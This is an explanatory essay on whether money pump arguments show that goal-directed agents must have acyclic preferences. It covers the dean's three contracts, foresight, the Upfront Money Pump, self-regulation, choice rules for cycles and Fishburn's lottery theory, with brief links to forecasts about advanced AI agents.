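# Do money pump arguments show that agents with goals must have acyclic preferences?

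## What is a money pump, and what is it supposed to prove?

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, use money pumps to test whether patterns of preference are rational. The best-known of these patterns is circular, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever option this agent has, it prefers another, so a trader can charge it for one swap after another until it has what it started with and less money. Many philosophers and economists conclude that circular preferences are irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence go further and expect that advanced systems will not have them.

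### Outcomes, prospects and preferences

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. For a traveller who cares about money and punctuality, "arrived on time, $40 poorer" is an outcome, but "arrived on time" is not, because it leaves out the money. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes. A cheap coach with a 70 percent chance of arriving on time and a 30 percent chance of arriving late is a prospect. A train that never runs late is a sure prospect, because it has only one possible outcome.

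An agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when it ranks A above B, as a traveller might rank the train above the coach. It is indifferent between them when it ranks them exactly equal, as most people do with two copies of the same newspaper. Preferences satisfy completeness when, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the method, gives the example of someone whose preferences are incomplete because they cannot compare an apple with an orange. This person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

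A souring can be used to distinguish such a preferential gap from indifference. A souring of a prospect is certain to be worse in one respect the agent cares about and is otherwise the same. A-minus denotes a souring of A. For example, an apple that costs five cents is a souring of a free apple. If the chooser were indifferent between the free apple and the orange, they would prefer the orange to the five-cent apple. With a preferential gap, they may still have no preference between the orange and the five-cent apple.

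A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that leads back to its starting point. Acyclicity is the condition that strict preferences contain no cycle of any length. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, to limit sugar intake. When they taste different, the drinker prefers the sweeter one. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

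Transitivity is stronger than acyclicity. It requires that an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Suppose the coffee drinker stops worrying about sugar intake and cares only about taste. The drinker is now indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but still prefers three lumps to one. These preferences violate transitivity, but they don't form a cycle because only one of them is strict.

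Cycles can arise from orderly reasoning. Gustafsson also mentions a committed democrat who prefers whatever most people prefer. If a third of the public ranks the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the remaining third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The democrat's preferences are therefore cyclic, even though every voter's ranking is acyclic.

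Expected utility theory rules such patterns out. It holds that some function u assigns a number, a utility, to each outcome o, such that the agent ranks prospect X at least as high as prospect Y exactly when

Σ p(o, X) · u(o) ≥ Σ p(o, Y) · u(o)

where p(o, X) is the probability of o in X and the sum runs over all outcomes. Say the traveller gives a utility of 10 to arriving on time by the cheap coach, 0 to arriving late by it, and 8 to arriving on time by the dearer train. The coach then scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, the train scores 8, and the traveller takes the train. An agent that ranks prospects by numbers in this way cannot have a cycle, because no three numbers can each be larger than the next all the way round a circle.

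For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms together imply the theory. Two are completeness and transitivity, which were just defined. The third, independence, requires that a preference between two prospects stay the same when the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into both. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They violate independence because cutting both chances of winning by a third reverses their preference. The fourth, continuity, requires that for any three prospects ranked best, middle and worst, a person prefer some gamble between the best and worst to the middle one, and prefer the middle one to some other such gamble. A person who prefers two candy bars to one, but would accept no chance of sudden death, however small, to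 get the second bar, violates continuity.

Gustafsson offers a money pump argument for each of the first three axioms and something close to one for continuity. The arguments need further assumptions, and some depend on others. For example, the argument for transitivity assumes that completeness has already been established. Acyclicity is much weaker than expected utility theory. An agent can avoid every cycle and still have preferential gaps or refuse any gamble that risks death, so a successful argument against cycles would leave most of the theory unproved.

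### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson illustrates the standard money pump with a story set in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the higher rank outweighs $500 of salary, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays $1,000 more than A, which is enough to outweigh the difference in rank, so the candidate prefers C to A. The dean knows these preferences and charges $20 for each exchange.

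| Exchange | Why the candidate accepts | Contract now held | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more salary | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| C for B | Higher rank for $500 less | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| B for A | Higher rank for $500 less | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

After three trades, each an improvement by the candidate's own ranking, the candidate has the original contract back and $60 less. The ranking hasn't changed, so the dean can begin again. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tells a similar story about an ice cream seller and explains the name by comparing the scheme to a water pump, since the seller can keep drawing money as long as the customer has any. The argument doesn't depend on the seller being greedy. Dougherty points out that the seller could just as well be a kindly old man who wants people to have the ice cream they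 like.

The story depends on the candidate being willing to pay for a contract they prefer. Gustafsson supports this with a principle: if an agent strictly prefers X to Y, the agent also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. This rules out someone who prefers C to A but would give up nothing to swap A for C. The reasoning is that a strict preference must have some margin, however thin, so a small enough loss won't cancel it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, make the same assumption: someone who prefers A to B would still prefer A after paying a little for it. The agent could instead give up time, comfort or anything else it cares about, which matters because an agent with no interest in money does nothing irrational by giving it away.

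The principle looks doubtful for an agent that cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins of the smallest denomination. One coin may be too much to pay to satisfy a very slight preference. Gustafsson answers by replacing the payment of a coin with a small chance of losing one. The exploiter then profits only some of the time but still risks nothing, which seems enough for the argument to work.

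A money pump argument only has to show that the agent makes one avoidable payment, however small. In Gustafsson's version, the agent swaps A for C and C for B at no charge, then pays once, at the last step, and ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A. Showing that the agent would pay without end requires a stronger assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a stamp collector who endlessly pays ten cents a swap, and notes that the collector must be willing to pay something for each preferred stamp no matter how much they have already spent. That is a strong assumption because people grow more careful as their money runs out.

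The dean's scheme also depends on the candidate judging each trade as though it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A candidate who knew all three offers in advance could take contract C, refuse the next exchange, and come out ahead, so a pump that works on someone with foresight needs a different arrangement of offers. Gustafsson accepts that the standard version is not very convincing for this reason. On his definition, a money pump argument must show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew from the start what it would face.

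### Where the argument came from

The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who remarked in the 1920s that a person whose bets and preferences broke certain axioms would buy a bet that was sure to lose. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) first published the three contracts in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, which sets out formal conditions for a rational ranking of alternatives. They credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the inspiration. Gustafsson traces the phrase "money pump" to work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips ten years later.

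In the 1955 paper, the candidate is a Mr. S., the trader is a cynical department head, and the bribes are $25. Davidson and colleagues call Mr. S. irrational mainly because he cannot make a rational choice, which they propose is one that selects an alternative to which the chooser prefers nothing else. Whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. They bring in the department head only afterward, to make the point obvious. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, accordingly reads the bribes as illustrating an inconsistency that Mr. S. would have even if nobody exploited it. Piper also notes that the original discussion concerned transitivity and that acyclicity was a later refinement.

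If that reading is right, the case against cycles could perhaps do without trading. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, doubts that it can. Mr. S.'s preferences compare two jobs at a time, and Levy argues that they need not determine what he prefers when all three are available. He might then choose the associate professorship and be content. This seems a fair objection to the simpler argument, and it helps explain why so much of the later debate has returned to sequences of offers.

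Davidson and colleagues thought their axioms could help with "description and prediction" as well as with judging whether a ranking is rational, and they reported that economists had found the axioms useful for forecasting behaviour in some areas. For this purpose they suggested treating a preference as a disposition that lasts over time, with particular choices as evidence of it. Three choices that form a circle are then evidence of cyclic preferences, though weaker evidence if the chooser changed his mind partway through.

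### Three claims that the argument may support

Later writers have drawn at least three different conclusions from the money pump. The first, the requirement claim, is that an agent with cyclic preferences is irrational. Gustafsson draws this conclusion. He does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects, so his argument does not depend on whether anyone will ever meet someone like the dean.

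The modelling claim is that acyclic preferences are a useful way to describe systems that bring about outcomes. One contributor to the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argued that if people had only a notion of preference that allowed cycles, they would need to invent an acyclic one, because it is "a much more useful mental tool" for talking about systems that choose by predicting the effects of their choices. Another contributor replied that this makes the conclusion look more natural than it is, since an agent can care about the whole course of events and not just the final outcome.

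The predictive claim is that capable agents will tend to have, or to acquire, acyclic preferences. It is usually part of a larger forecast about artificial intelligence. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley sets out the reasoning in order to criticise it: agents that do not behave like expected utility maximisers are liable to pursue strategies that are worse than others available to them; sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not do that; so those agents will behave like expected utility maximisers. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of a philosophical paper on whether AI will avoid exploitation, traces the idea to Omohundro in 2008. The forecast covers all the axioms, so it could fail for the others and still hold for acyclicity. Unlike the requirement claim, it can also be tested by measurement. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, tests language models' choices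 against the four axioms.

An imaginary university shows that the three claims are distinct. Suppose that every professor there has Mr. S.'s cycle over the three contracts, that such a cycle is irrational, and that the dean makes each professor only one offer in a career. Then the requirement claim is true. But the cycle costs the professors nothing, and even the most capable of them may keep it until retirement, so the predictive claim is false.

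Now suppose the dean knocks on every door every morning. Professors who keep trading run out of money and leave, and those who stay settle on a fixed ranking. The predictive claim has come true, but this could happen even if the requirement claim were false and cyclic preferences were a harmless quirk of taste rather than irrational.

In the example of the dean who makes one offer per career, suppose an economist wants to predict which professors would leave for a rival university that pays $9,000. The economist can give every job a single score based on rank and salary, and the forecasts may be very good, because the cycle only shows up among the three contracts at the professors' own university. The modelling claim is true for this purpose, although the professors still have cyclic preferences and the predictive claim is still false. The same method does badly at forecasting trades in the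 dean's office, because any ranking of A, B and C gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong, whether or not the professors are irrational.

Mr. S. at least has a ranking, though an odd one, and his department head knows what it is. For agents in general, human or artificial, the question is whether pursuing goals in the world requires acyclic preferences, so that an agent with a cycle has gone wrong by its own standards, or whether acyclicity is only a convenient way for others to describe what the agent does.

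## Does a preference cycle still cost an agent that foresees every offer?

The dean's scheme works on a candidate who doesn't know what the next offer will be. That weakens the argument, because anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader. Homeowners who sell just before the city announces a new railway station lose money too, but their loss doesn't show that their preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), therefore requires, as Gustafsson does, that the agent know from the start what offers it will face.

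### How foresight stops the standard pump

An agent that knows all the offers can use backward induction. It predicts its last choice first, uses that prediction to work out the choice before it, and so on back to the present. Gustafsson applies this method to the standard pump, in which the agent holds A and can swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A-minus. The offers stop as soon as the agent refuses one.

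If the agent reached the last offer, it would hold B and would swap it for A-minus, which it prefers. One offer earlier, it would hold C and would refuse to swap it for B, because that would lead to A-minus and it prefers C. At the start, then, accepting leads to C and refusing leaves it with A. It prefers C to A, so it swaps once and stops. Only the last swap costs the agent anything in this version, so the exploiter earns nothing.

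This reasoning assumes that the agent prefers C to A-minus, which is plausible for someone who already prefers C to A. Rabinowicz also considers an agent that prefers A-minus to C. It would accept both later swaps, but it would foresee this and keep A from the start. He shows that the same holds for any number of options and rounds. The agent correctly predicts where the first trade will lead, so it makes that trade only if it prefers the result to what it already has.

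To avoid paying, the agent has to predict its own choices, not just survey the possible results. Gustafsson describes a naive chooser who looks over all the results, picks an acceptable one and sets out for it. Suppose a naive candidate sets out for the associate professorship, B, and reaches it by accepting the first two swaps. By then they can no longer get A for free, and they prefer A-minus to B, so they pay to get A-minus.

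By 2000 many philosophers had concluded that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz had argued for this himself in 1995.

### A dean who repeats his offers

In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that works on agents who use backward induction, provided the exploiter is persistent. Suppose the dean visits the candidate three times, with one offer each time. If the candidate accepts an offer, the dean brings the next one in the series on his next visit, and if the candidate refuses, the dean repeats the same offer.

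The final contract now depends only on how many swaps the candidate makes. They keep A if they make none, and end up with C after one swap, B after two and A-minus after three. They prefer C to A, B to C, and A-minus to B, so they always prefer the result of one more swap. At the last visit they will therefore accept, whatever they hold. They know this at the second visit, so they accept then too, because refusing would only mean one swap fewer. At the first visit they foresee accepting both later offers, so accepting leads to A-minus and refusing leads to B. They prefer A-minus, so they make all three swaps and pay to end up with the contract they started with.

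Dougherty explains that refusing the first trade no longer guarantees that the customer keeps what they have, because they might still accept later ones. Rabinowicz proves that the pump works with any number of options and rounds, as long as the payments never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

The repeated offers also weaken Levy's objection that preferences between pairs of jobs leave open what Mr. S. would choose from all three, because the dean never offers him more than two contracts at once. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent could still make a reasonable choice from the whole set of options, and vicious if it could not. His pump works on agents with either kind of cycle.

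But backward induction has a well-known difficulty. The candidate must predict what they would do at every point in the series, including points they could reach only by making a mistake, and someone who has just made one mistake may make another. In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational acts could become a bad habit.

Suppose the candidate expects to get flustered if they accept the dean's first offer. They would then turn down the next two, against their own preferences, and end up with C. If they refuse the first offer, they expect to stay calm, accept the next two and end up with B. They prefer B to C, so they should refuse. Accepting would be a mistake, which fits the prediction that they get flustered only after a mistake. These expectations are consistent, and the candidate pays nothing.

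A defender of the pump can exclude this case only by assuming that rationality requires people to trust their later judgment even after they have chosen irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible. Rabinowicz suggested in 2000 that in a short pump, an agent firmly committed to backward induction could dismiss a few lapses as isolated mistakes. That is probably true of many agents, but the claim that agents must have acyclic preferences covers every agent with a cycle, including those who would lose confidence after one bad choice.

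### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz remove this difficulty by reversing the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A. The exploiter first offers A-minus for A, a trade that would only lose the agent money. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and after a second refusal, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the series. An agent that refuses all three keeps A and pays nothing.

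Backward induction starts from the last offer, in the top row.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accepts, because it prefers C to A |
| Second: B for A | B | C | Accepts, because it prefers B to C |
| First: A-minus for A | A-minus | B | Accepts, because it prefers A-minus to B |

So the agent pays at once. The dean could offer to stop making offers if the candidate hands over $20. The candidate knows that if they refuse, they will take the associate professorship, because turning it down would lead them to take the assistant professorship, which they like less. They would rather be a full professor who is $20 poorer, so they accept. In effect, they pay the dean not to give them the next choice, and the dean never has to hand over either of the other contracts.

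Every choice that backward induction recommends in this pump ends the series, which makes the pump what Gustafsson calls a BI-terminating decision problem. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how the agent would behave after a mistake. It needs only the weaker assumption that an agent that has made no irrational choice stays rational and trusts itself to be rational at any later point it can reach without an irrational choice.

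Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent could refuse both A-minus and B without being irrational. It would then still be rational when the exploiter offered C, and it would accept. It would know this when deciding about B, so refusing B would amount to choosing C over B, which is irrational for an agent that prefers B. At least one of the two refusals must therefore be irrational.

Now suppose that refusing A-minus is not irrational. Then refusing B must be irrational. The agent would still be rational when the exploiter offered B, so it would accept. It would know this when deciding about A-minus, so refusing A-minus would amount to choosing B over A-minus. That is irrational because the agent prefers A-minus. This contradicts the supposition, so refusing A-minus is irrational and the agent has to pay.

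A critic could reply that paying may also be irrational, in which case the agent acts irrationally whatever it does. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that an agent has a good reason to pay if it expects to take B otherwise, and that nothing in the case contradicts this.

They also explain why no such proof works for the persistent dean. If refusing the dean's first offer is rational, they can show that the candidate ends up with B. To get a contradiction, they would also have to show that accepting leads to A-minus. But accepting might be irrational, and a candidate who chose irrationally once might not choose sensibly afterward.

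Rabinowicz had come close to this design in 2001. He described a sequence in which an agent with cyclic preferences keeps A, even though it could have had A plus some extra money for free. The agent misses a benefit but pays no one, and Rabinowicz still thought that true exploitation required a problem that was not BI-terminating. The Upfront Money Pump shows that an agent can be exploited in a BI-terminating problem, by replacing the benefit for accepting the last trade with a cost for accepting the first.

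### Longer cycles and larger losses

The same design works for a cycle of any length. Suppose an agent prefers A₁ to A₂, A₂ to A₃, and so on down to Aₙ, but prefers Aₙ to A₁. It starts with A₁. The exploiter first offers a souring of A₁, then A₂, then A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. The agent would accept Aₙ at the last offer, so it would accept Aₙ₋₁ at the offer before that, and so on back to the first offer, where it accepts the souring of A₁.

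The loss can also be large. In Gustafsson's Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, the last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, and the one before that is A for three cents. The price keeps rising by a cent with each step back, until the first offer is A for $1,000,000.02. The agent accepts that offer, although it already has A and could keep it for free. The series has about a hundred million offers, but the exploiter makes only one of them.

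The ruinous version needs a much stronger assumption about the agent's preferences. The agent must be willing to pay one cent more for whichever of two neighbouring options in the cycle it prefers, however much the two already cost. The example of the endless stamp trader needs the same assumption. But the claim that agents with goals must have acyclic preferences doesn't depend on the ruinous version, because one small avoidable payment is enough to support it.

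### Could the agent really have kept A?

Some critics deny that the agent in the Upfront Money Pump gives up anything it could have had. To keep A without paying, it would have to refuse C later, and at the start it has no way to ensure that it will. On this view, A-minus is the best result it can secure, so taking it is sensible.

Gustafsson accepts that the payment is sensible given the agent's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves. The exploiter would let the agent leave with A, and the only obstacle is that the agent will want C when C is offered. It prefers C to A because of the cycle, so the cycle prevents it from leaving with A. This reply seems right, but it doesn't yet show that a person is irrational if their preferences prevent their own satisfaction. Rabinowicz, who invented the repeated-offers pump, doubts that such a person must be irrational.

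Dougherty tries to do without backward induction. In his deluxe money pump, the customer starts with one unit of each good, such as a pint of each of three flavours of ice cream. They can swap a unit of A for one of C, then a unit of C for one of B, and then a unit of B plus a small payment for one of A. A customer who accepts all three trades ends up with the same three pints and less money. The customer prefers to accept each trade whatever they do about the other two, so they don't need to predict anything.

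Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that this version requires goods that come in interchangeable units, and a customer who wants an extra pint of chocolate just as much however many pints they already have. Employment contracts don't qualify, since nobody can hold the same full professorship twice at once. The customer's choice about one trade must also have no effect on their later choices, which is hard to guarantee if an irrational choice can make them less rational afterward.

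### Self-regulation

Ahmed (2017), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, suspects that many people have cyclic preferences. He proposes a general approach to sequences of choices, which Gustafsson calls self-regulation, and says it protects such people from the newer pumps as well as the old one. A self-regulating agent considers which results it would choose if all of them were available at once. Where it can, it then avoids any step after which its own permissible choices might lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full set.

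An agent with cyclic preferences needs an unusual rule for choosing among its options, because for every option in the cycle there is another it prefers. Gustafsson uses a more lenient rule, which rejects an option only if the agent prefers some rival both to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. Among A, A-minus, B and C, this rules out only A-minus, because the agent prefers A both to A-minus and to B, the only option to which it prefers A-minus. So a self-regulating agent refuses A-minus in the Upfront Money Pump. Since the other two offers are free, the exploiter gets no money.

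Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction also applies to self-regulating agents. An agent that refuses A-minus knows it will end up with B, even though it prefers A-minus to B. Gustafsson reports two answers from Ahmed. The first is that nobody exploits these agents, even if they are irrational. The second is that an agent should compare each option with everything it could get by any sequence of choices, even sequences it knows it won't follow. Gustafsson thinks the second answer assumes the point at issue, because it is basically self-regulation again.

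The disagreement is about whether A should count when the agent makes its first choice. Nobody would stop the agent from getting A by refusing every offer, but it knows that it won't refuse C. Gustafsson's charge seems fair, though a defender of self-regulation could bring it against a proof that compares only A-minus and B.

Gustafsson dismisses Ahmed's other answer as irrelevant to whether rationality requires acyclic preferences. But it matters a good deal to the prediction that capable agents will lose their cycles because cycles cost them money. An agent that can choose in a way that keeps both its cycle and its money has less reason to change, whether or not philosophers would call that way of choosing rational.

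Gustafsson also looks for a pump that would take money from self-regulating agents. He first considers a design by the philosopher John Cantwell, in which the agent chooses one of three doors. Behind one are A-minus and B, behind another B-minus and C, and behind the last C-minus and A. Whichever door it opens, the agent takes the soured option, although another door offered the same thing unsoured. But an agent that started with A might leave with B-minus or C-minus, in which case it hasn't paid for something it already had, and the exploiter may have had to give up something valuable to get the payment.

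His own design uses chance. Suppose the candidate will receive one of the three contracts by lot, with equal chances. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave the candidate alone for $20. If the candidate refuses, then after the draw the dean will offer, for $40, the contract they prefer to the one they drew: C if they drew A, A if they drew B, and B if they drew C. The candidate would accept in each case, as long as $40 is too little to outweigh the preference. Refusing the first offer therefore gives them an equal chance of each contract for $40, while accepting it gives them the same chances for $20. So the candidate pays $20, although refusing both offers would have given them the same chances for free.

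Self-regulation doesn't help here. It forbids steps that lead to results the agent would never pick, but only where the agent can avoid such steps. The candidate would never pick either result from the table, because they prefer the free draw to both, but every step now open to them leads to a payment.

For this pump, Gustafsson also assumes that people prefer one gamble to another if the second gives the same chances of the same things, each with a small loss attached. A candidate with cyclic preferences might instead compare the gambles draw by draw and favor the $40 version over the free one, since in every draw it leads to a contract they prefer to the one they drew. Gustafsson notes that, given these preferences, the two methods rank the gambles in opposite orders. Anyone who accepts both methods thus has a reason, independent of trading, to reject the cycle.

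In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) ask what follows if an agent is safe from exploitation. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps, add a requirement they call maximal opportunism, and show that behaviour can meet both conditions while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two more conditions to prove that the agent chooses as though it had a single ordering of its options. Avoiding exploitation therefore doesn't by itself guarantee orderly preferences. Gustafsson mentions that they suggest an idea similar to self-regulation. Their result doesn't contradict his, because his argument also relies on premises about how a rational agent chooses.

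### The premises of the argument

Gustafsson lists six premises for acyclicity, and he builds others into the description of the case or uses them along the way. The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects to how they fit together. She argues that money pump arguments of this kind rely on two different standards of success, and that neither standard supports both the backward induction and the criticism of the agent for losing A. Backward induction makes sense if the agent aims at each moment to get what it then prefers among the options still open to it. To criticise the agent for losing A, we have to judge its success by what was open to it at the beginning.

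Gustafsson sees no reason to reject either standard. They never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory, and he thinks an agent whose preferences force it to fail one of them is irrational for that reason. This argument won't persuade someone who accepts only one standard.

The full argument needs twelve premises:

1. The agent knows every offer before the series begins, which is part of the description of the case and not in dispute.
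2. The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, although some critics object that it should be free to revise them.
3. An agent that strictly prefers one prospect to another also prefers some souring of the first to the second, which is doubtful for an agent that cares only about things in whole units.
4. As long as it has made no irrational choice, the agent stays rational and trusts itself to be rational wherever rational choices can take it, which is much less contested than full backward induction.
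5. The agent compares its options by the results it predicts they will lead to, which defenders of self-regulation dispute.
6. If refusing an offer is irrational, then rationality requires the agent to accept it, which is not a point of contention here.
7. What is rational at a point of choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from it (decision-tree separability), which some defenders of resolute choice deny.
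8. The agent is able to follow any plan open to it, including refusing every offer, which is contested by those who say it cannot secure its own later refusals.
9. A-minus counts as the same outcome whether or not the agent could have kept A, which is contested by those who would tell outcomes apart more finely.
10. An exploiter could in principle make this series of offers for the options in the cycle, which is contested for options that cannot occur in the required order.
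11. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, which is contested because some philosophers, including Rabinowicz, think a person can be exploitable without being irrational.
12. Preferences that would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in every situation, which is contested on the ground that an agent may never expect to meet such an exploiter.

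## Can an agent with a preference cycle make a plan and keep to it?

An agent that knows every offer in advance can decide where it wants to end up and refuse any offer that would take it elsewhere. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate could resolve to refuse all three of the dean's offers and keep the full professorship for free. To do this, they must first choose an outcome to aim for, which is hard because for each contract there is another they prefer. They must also be able to refuse contract C when the dean finally offers it, even though they will prefer it to the contract they hold.

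### Which outcome to aim at

Suppose the dean lets the candidate choose among all four possible results at once: contracts A, B and C for free, and A-minus, which is contract A for $20. The table lists the candidate's preferences. One option beats another if the candidate prefers it to the other.

| Option | What it beats | What beats it |
|---|---|---|
| A: full professor, $5,000 | B, A-minus | C |
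| B: associate professor, $5,500 | C | A, A-minus |
| C: assistant professor, $6,000 | A, A-minus | B |
| A-minus: contract A for $20 | B | A, C |

The most familiar rule of choice permits an option only if no other available option is preferred to it. This rule excludes all four options, so the candidate needs a different one.

The political scientist Thomas Schwartz proposed a rule for choosing from a cycle in the early 1970s. A group of options qualifies if no option outside it beats any option inside it, and no smaller group within it meets that condition. The agent may choose any member of a qualifying group. If such a group contains A, it must also contain C, which beats A. It must then contain B, which beats C, and A-minus, which beats B. Starting from any other option gives the same result, so only the group of all four qualifies. Both Gustafsson and Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: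 What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, point out that the rule therefore permits the candidate to pay $20 for a contract they could have for free.

The uncovered-choice rule, which Gustafsson used to work out what self-regulating agents would do, is stricter. Nicholas Miller introduced the idea in 1980 in the study of majority voting. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. The rule permits exactly those options that nothing covers. C beats A but doesn't cover it, because A beats B and C does not. A and A-minus both beat B but don't cover it, because B beats C and they do not. B beats C but doesn't cover it, because C beats A and B does not. So the rule permits A, B and C, and forbids only A-minus, which A covers.

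Thoma explains why this is a reasonable ground for rejecting an option. The candidate prefers A to A-minus, and A does at least as well as A-minus in every comparison with a third option, so the candidate has no reason to choose A-minus while A is available.

The result depends on the candidate preferring C to A-minus. If they preferred A-minus to C, while still preferring C to A, then A-minus would beat C and A wouldn't. Nothing would cover A-minus, so the rule would permit the candidate to pay. The candidate would then rank an assistant professorship above a free full professorship but below a full professorship that cost $20, which is odd, though cyclic preferences are odd too.

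Whether the rule permits a contract also depends on which other contracts are available. If the dean removes contract A, A-minus takes its place in the cycle, since A-minus beats B, B beats C, and C beats A-minus. Nothing covers any of these three, so A-minus becomes a permissible choice. An outcome that the candidate rightly excluded at the start can therefore become acceptable later, just because a better one is no longer available.

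### Drawing lots

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn's theory allows the agent to choose a lottery over the contracts instead. Expected utility theory gives each option a number of its own. Fishburn's theory, which he published in 1982, gives a number φ(x, y) to each pair of options. The number is positive if the agent prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) is the same number with the opposite sign. To compare two lotteries p and q, one averages over all the pairs of results they might produce:

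φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y)

The agent prefers p to q exactly when this sum is positive. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, note that the theory reduces to expected utility theory if φ(x, y) is always a difference in utility, u(x) − u(y). Without that restriction, the theory allows cyclic preferences.

Suppose all the candidate's preferences count equally, so that φ(x, y) is 1 whenever they prefer x to y. Then, as Brandl and Brandt (2017) explain in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, the candidate prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result. Consider a draw that gives an equal chance of each of the three free contracts. Compared with simply having contract A, the draw is worse if it produces B, better if it produces C, and no different if it produces A:

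φ(draw, A) = 1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = 0

The draw ties with B and with C in the same way. Against A-minus it scores 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = 1/3, because A and C are better than A-minus and B is worse. Every other lottery is a mixture of these four options, so no lottery beats the draw, and the draw beats any lottery that includes a chance of A-minus.

In Fishburn's theory, every finite set of options has an unbeaten lottery, even if the preferences contain cycles. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Voting theorists call such lotteries maximal lotteries when the preferences are those of a majority. Becker and colleagues design a market that relies on a more general version of the result. Each participant gets an equal budget of artificial money, buys chances of receiving various objects, and chooses a lottery that no other affordable lottery beats.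 They prove that the market always has an equilibrium in which nobody prefers another person's lottery to their own, even if participants have cyclic preferences. They quote Fishburn, who wrote of transitivity that he had long ago "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory".

The best odds change if some preferences are stronger than others. In rock, paper, scissors, a careful player chooses each move a third of the time. If beating scissors with rock were worth four times as much as any other win, the player should choose paper two thirds of the time, and rock and scissors one sixth of the time each.

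Brandl and Brandt find the same proportions in an example where a hundred delegates divide a national budget. Majorities prefer proposal A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. The unbeaten compromise is one sixth of A, one sixth of B and two thirds of C, which gives 25 percent of the money to education, 26.7 percent to transport, 30 percent to health and 18.3 percent to the military.

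Brandl and Brandt also use mixtures to answer the money pump. They argue that the pump works because the exploiter splits the choice into separate pairs and never lets the agent choose from all the mixtures of the three options. An agent that could choose from all of them would take its favourite and wouldn't want to exchange it. This is convincing for budgets, because a parliament can enact a compromise and keep it. But the candidate can't hold one third of a full professorship. They can only hold a ticket in a draw, and once the draw has produced contract A, they prefer C to it, just as before.

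An agent with a preference cycle can therefore make a plan, though its preferences don't settle every detail. It can rule out paying for a contract it already has. If its preferences have definite strengths, it can also work out the odds for a random draw to which it prefers no other option. But it has no reason to favour a particular contract in the cycle, and whichever one it ends up with, it will prefer another. Suppose the candidate rolls a die before the dean's first offer, with two numbers for each free contract, and the die picks A. To keep to the plan, they still have to turn down C when the dean offers it, even though they prefer C to A.

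### Does the argument assume an agent without memory?

Whether the candidate may turn down C depends on whether a principle called decision-tree separability is true. A decision tree is a diagram of every choice an agent might face and everything each choice could lead to. The principle is that whether an option is rationally required, permitted or forbidden at a choice point doesn't depend on parts of the tree the agent cannot reach from that point. When the dean offers C for A, the candidate can reach only C and A. Under the principle, the two earlier offers and the candidate's original plan are therefore irrelevant, and the candidate should take C because they prefer it to A.

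Some contributors to online discussions object that the money pump works only on an agent without memory, who treats each offer as though the earlier ones had never happened. On this view, someone who knows that the dean wants to lead them in a circle can look over the whole series of offers, pick a result that doesn't involve paying for nothing, and refuse anything that leads away from it. They may have to turn down contracts they would like better, but they know why.

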